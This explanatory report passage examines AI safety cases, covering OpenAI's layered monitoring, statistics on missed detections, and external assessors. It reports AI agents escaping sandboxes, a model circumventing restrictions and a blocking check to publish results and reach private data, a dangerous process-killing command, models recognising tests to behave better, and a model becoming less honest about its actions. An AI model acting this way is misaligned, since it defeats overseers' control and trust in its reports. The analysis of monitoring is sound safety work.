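The replay should not count as an independent trial, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the original incident and could have designed it for that case. Diario TI notes that no outside body has published a validation of the replay. The original agents ran in an evaluation where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, so the main fault in July was the lack of monitoring. A replay with the monitors on cannot show that OpenAI will use them for every new job.

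The September case is a success, but OpenAI knows about it because its monitors caught it. As with the mopping robot's alarm log, a list of detected escapes can show how quickly the monitors caught them but not how often the monitors missed one.

Diario TI describes four layers of monitoring at OpenAI, beginning with detectors that need little computation and examine a model's internal activity, and ending with automated investigators that compare the agent's record with network logs. OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the first does not flag, which can help to find missed cases. A single missed case has a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample. If there are 59, the chance of including at least one is about 95 per cent. The second layer still has to detect the misbehaviour, and it may miss the same kinds of cases as the first.

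An alert also has to lead to action. In the September case, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* (2026), the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. With Control Room, a case would end after about 46 minutes if the alert took 15 minutes and the decision took the full 30. The 35-second delay is little more than 1 per cent of that time, so deciding faster would help much more than eliminating the delay.

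A better objective would cover the whole sequence. For example, it could require that in at least 95 per cent of escapes, the agent produces no output later than 60 minutes after leaving its sandbox. OpenAI could test this by staging 59 or more escapes of different kinds in a closed network, without telling the staff on duty when they would happen. It would also have to justify the 60 minutes. The agents in July took more than a day to breach Hugging Face, but another agent might do serious harm in five minutes.

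### Failures that appeared only in use

After training, the main difficulty is the shift between tests and real use. OpenAI described an example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). It had given a limited number of staff access to a model it had built to work by itself for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

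In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the task's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent about an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then published the results. Earlier models had stopped when they met such a restriction. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and worked around a check that had blocked it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI began to monitor whole sequences of actions.

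A short test can miss this kind of failure for two reasons. First, longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. If an agent had a constant 0.1 per cent chance of an unauthorised action in each hour, at least one such action would occur in 0.1 per cent of one-hour tests but in 9.5 per cent of 100-hour tasks. Second, the hourly rate may rise with time. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so a rate measured in the first hour may be too low for the fiftieth.

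OpenAI made new tests from the failures it had observed, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and added a monitor that can pause a session. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

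These results are good evidence that the changes helped with the known failures, but weaker evidence about new ones, just as held-out patients are no longer a fair test once a model has been retrained on them. OpenAI acknowledges that the replays do not repeat exactly, because the model's choices vary and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. A model that behaves well in one replay may misbehave in the next, so each case needs many repeats.

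The severity ratings need justification as well. One action rated low was a command to end every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. The command timed out and did not run, but on a machine that responded faster, it could have destroyed other work. A safety case should rate an action by the harm it could plausibly have caused, using a scale the team wrote before it knew the outcome.

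### Models that recognise tests

A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. A robot's test results can mislead because the test rooms differ from the rooms where it is used, but a language model may behave differently on the same task if something reveals that it is a test. Bounds on the failure rate in use that assume covariate shift then no longer apply, because they require a given task to have the same failure rate in testing and in use.

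Suppose a model takes an unauthorised action in 2 per cent of real tasks, but detects 90 per cent of tests and takes no unauthorised actions in those. In 1,000 tests, the team would expect only two unauthorised actions, a rate of 0.2 per cent. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the real rate.

If the team can tell which tests the model recognised, it can exclude them. The two failures then come from 100 valid tests, which gives the correct rate of 2 per cent. But with so few valid tests, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound is about 6 per cent. To show that the true rate is below 1 per cent, the team would need about 300 valid tests without a failure, or 3,000 tests in total. If the model recognised 99 per cent of tests, the team would need 30,000.

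This gives developers a way to choose the blocking thresholds that OpenAI's guidelines call for. They decide how many valid tests their claim needs and how many tests they can run. If they need 300 and can run 1,500, the model may recognise at most 80 per cent of them. If it recognises more, too few valid tests remain to support the claim, however well the model behaves in them.

The calculation depends on detecting when the model recognises a test. This is easiest when the model writes in its chain of thought that a task looks like a test, but it could recognise one without saying so. OpenAI's November account uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI now measures it during training and before deployment. If monitorability falls, an assessor should also have less confidence in the behavioural tests, because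 the team can no longer tell which of them were valid.

Records of real use are another check, because they include tasks that nobody designed as tests. If unauthorised actions are much more common in real use than in testing, the team has found a shift, even if it does not know whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the tests.

### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests before release can still show that a model is not ready. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In an explanation quoted by Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had become less honest about which actions it had taken and worse at staying within its authority. It continued without permission or used outside tools and services when doing so might be unsafe.

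The decision shows that unfavourable test results can stop a release at OpenAI. It also shows that evidence about one model does not carry over to the next, even when the two are closely related and appear weeks apart.

Jain reported the results relative to GPT-6 Astra. A comparison helps detect a decline, but a safety objective also needs a fixed limit. If a developer let the rate of unauthorised actions rise by 10 per cent with each release, it would more than double in eight releases.

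A model's dishonesty about its actions also weakens other evidence. A team that asks a model whether it changed any files cannot rely on the answer if the model sometimes answers falsely. The safety case then has to use logs the model cannot alter, which is one reason the September guidelines call for them.

### Four arguments for a safe model

Two proposals from 2024 offer ways to assemble this evidence into a complete case. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, sort the possible arguments into four groups:

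- **Inability:** The model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- **Control:** The model may be capable, but safeguards would prevent it from succeeding.
- **Trustworthiness:** The model could cause a catastrophe but would not do so.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the system to be safe.

An inability argument is usually the easiest to test, but developers lose the ability to use it as models improve. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability, so it could not base a safety case on their inability to attack computer systems. Its sandboxes and monitors support a control argument, and its alignment training supports an argument from trustworthiness.

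If a model can recognise tests, this weakens the argument from trustworthiness most, because that argument relies mainly on good behaviour in tests. A control argument can draw on testers who deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. But if the testers are AI models, they might not try as hard as they can, so the team should check that they find gaps that engineers have planted in the safeguards.

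Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and leave the choice of argument open. A developer could combine the two proposals. For example, the objective might be to limit the chance that an agent breaks into another company's systems, the scope one model in internal use, and the argument that safeguards would stop any attempt. The evidence would include staged escapes and monitoring records.

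### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this work uses the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Both 2024 proposals justify safety cases partly by their use in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this history is relevant only if AI developers adopt those industries' techniques.

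Feakins and colleagues mainly object that Clymer and colleagues concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model, whereas engineers in established industries begin a safety case early in a system's development and maintain it until the system goes out of service. They give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Tests such as firing birds at an engine confirm part of the argument, but nobody would rest the whole argument on the fact that test aircraft had not crashed.

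They also criticise the structure of some of these cases. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them. They object to separate cases for stages such as pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text before reinforcement learning, because this could hide problems that arise from decisions at several stages. In their own paper, they work through a safety argument about models that hide their true aims and models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction.

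The 2024 proposals partly answer this objection. Clymer and colleagues say that developers could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues consider this insufficient because it still treats training and deployment separately. The objection applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who want developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and who count design, training and fine-tuning as development.

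OpenAI's guidelines also address part of the criticism, because they require an argument before and during training. But they apply only to reinforcement learning. If a weakness began in pretraining, a team could write a sound case for its own reinforcement learning run without examining the cause. A single case that covers the model from design to retirement would make it clearer who has to look for that cause.

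The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a different objection, that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. That answer is reasonable if the developer writes the case during development, but it does not help much if the developer writes it the week before a release, when everyone involved already wants to approve the release.

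### Other developers and outside assessors

Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. In 2024, Anthropic researchers published sketches of safety arguments for more capable models. They thought a full case could run to hundreds of pages and should ideally end in a bound on the probability that training or deploying the system causes a catastrophe. They also thought a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was probably infeasible.

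*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares the developers' commitments at that time. Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. If a Google DeepMind model reached an alert threshold, the company's safety councils would review the response plan and approve it where appropriate. These commitments assign responsibility, but an assessor would still need to know what level of risk counts as acceptable.

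The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since built on the framework by Clymer and colleagues, producing a sketch of a control argument and a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Developers can use these as starting points, but they still need evidence about their particular model.

Regulators challenge safety cases in nuclear power and offshore oil. For OpenAI, part of that work now falls to assessors who agree their access with the company. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with four organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), sets out the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could work covertly against their developers. They will assess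 four claims:

- A1: Training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight.
- A2: Strong tests do not lead models to subvert it.
- A3: Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- A4: Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

This structure is useful because it states claims that evidence could refute. A3 depends on A4, since finding no attempts is reassuring only if the search would have found any that occurred. The assessors should establish A4 first and give little weight to A3 if they cannot. A2 also depends on how often the models recognised the tests.

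METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. This could provide an estimate of missed cases, which the two timed alerts do not provide. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of alignment tests, with access to safety case documents.

Critics consider the access too narrow. Three former OpenAI safety researchers regard the new arrangement as a retreat from chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI replies that its rules balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential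 information, but Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed using safety arguments more widely. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before their models crossed agreed capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argues that common standards would let a cautious company pause without falling behind its rivals.

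OpenAI suggests using perplexity and other tests to define the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if eight continuations were equally likely. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI Proposes Limits and Safeguards for Superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity would be hard to compare across developers and that it misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds.
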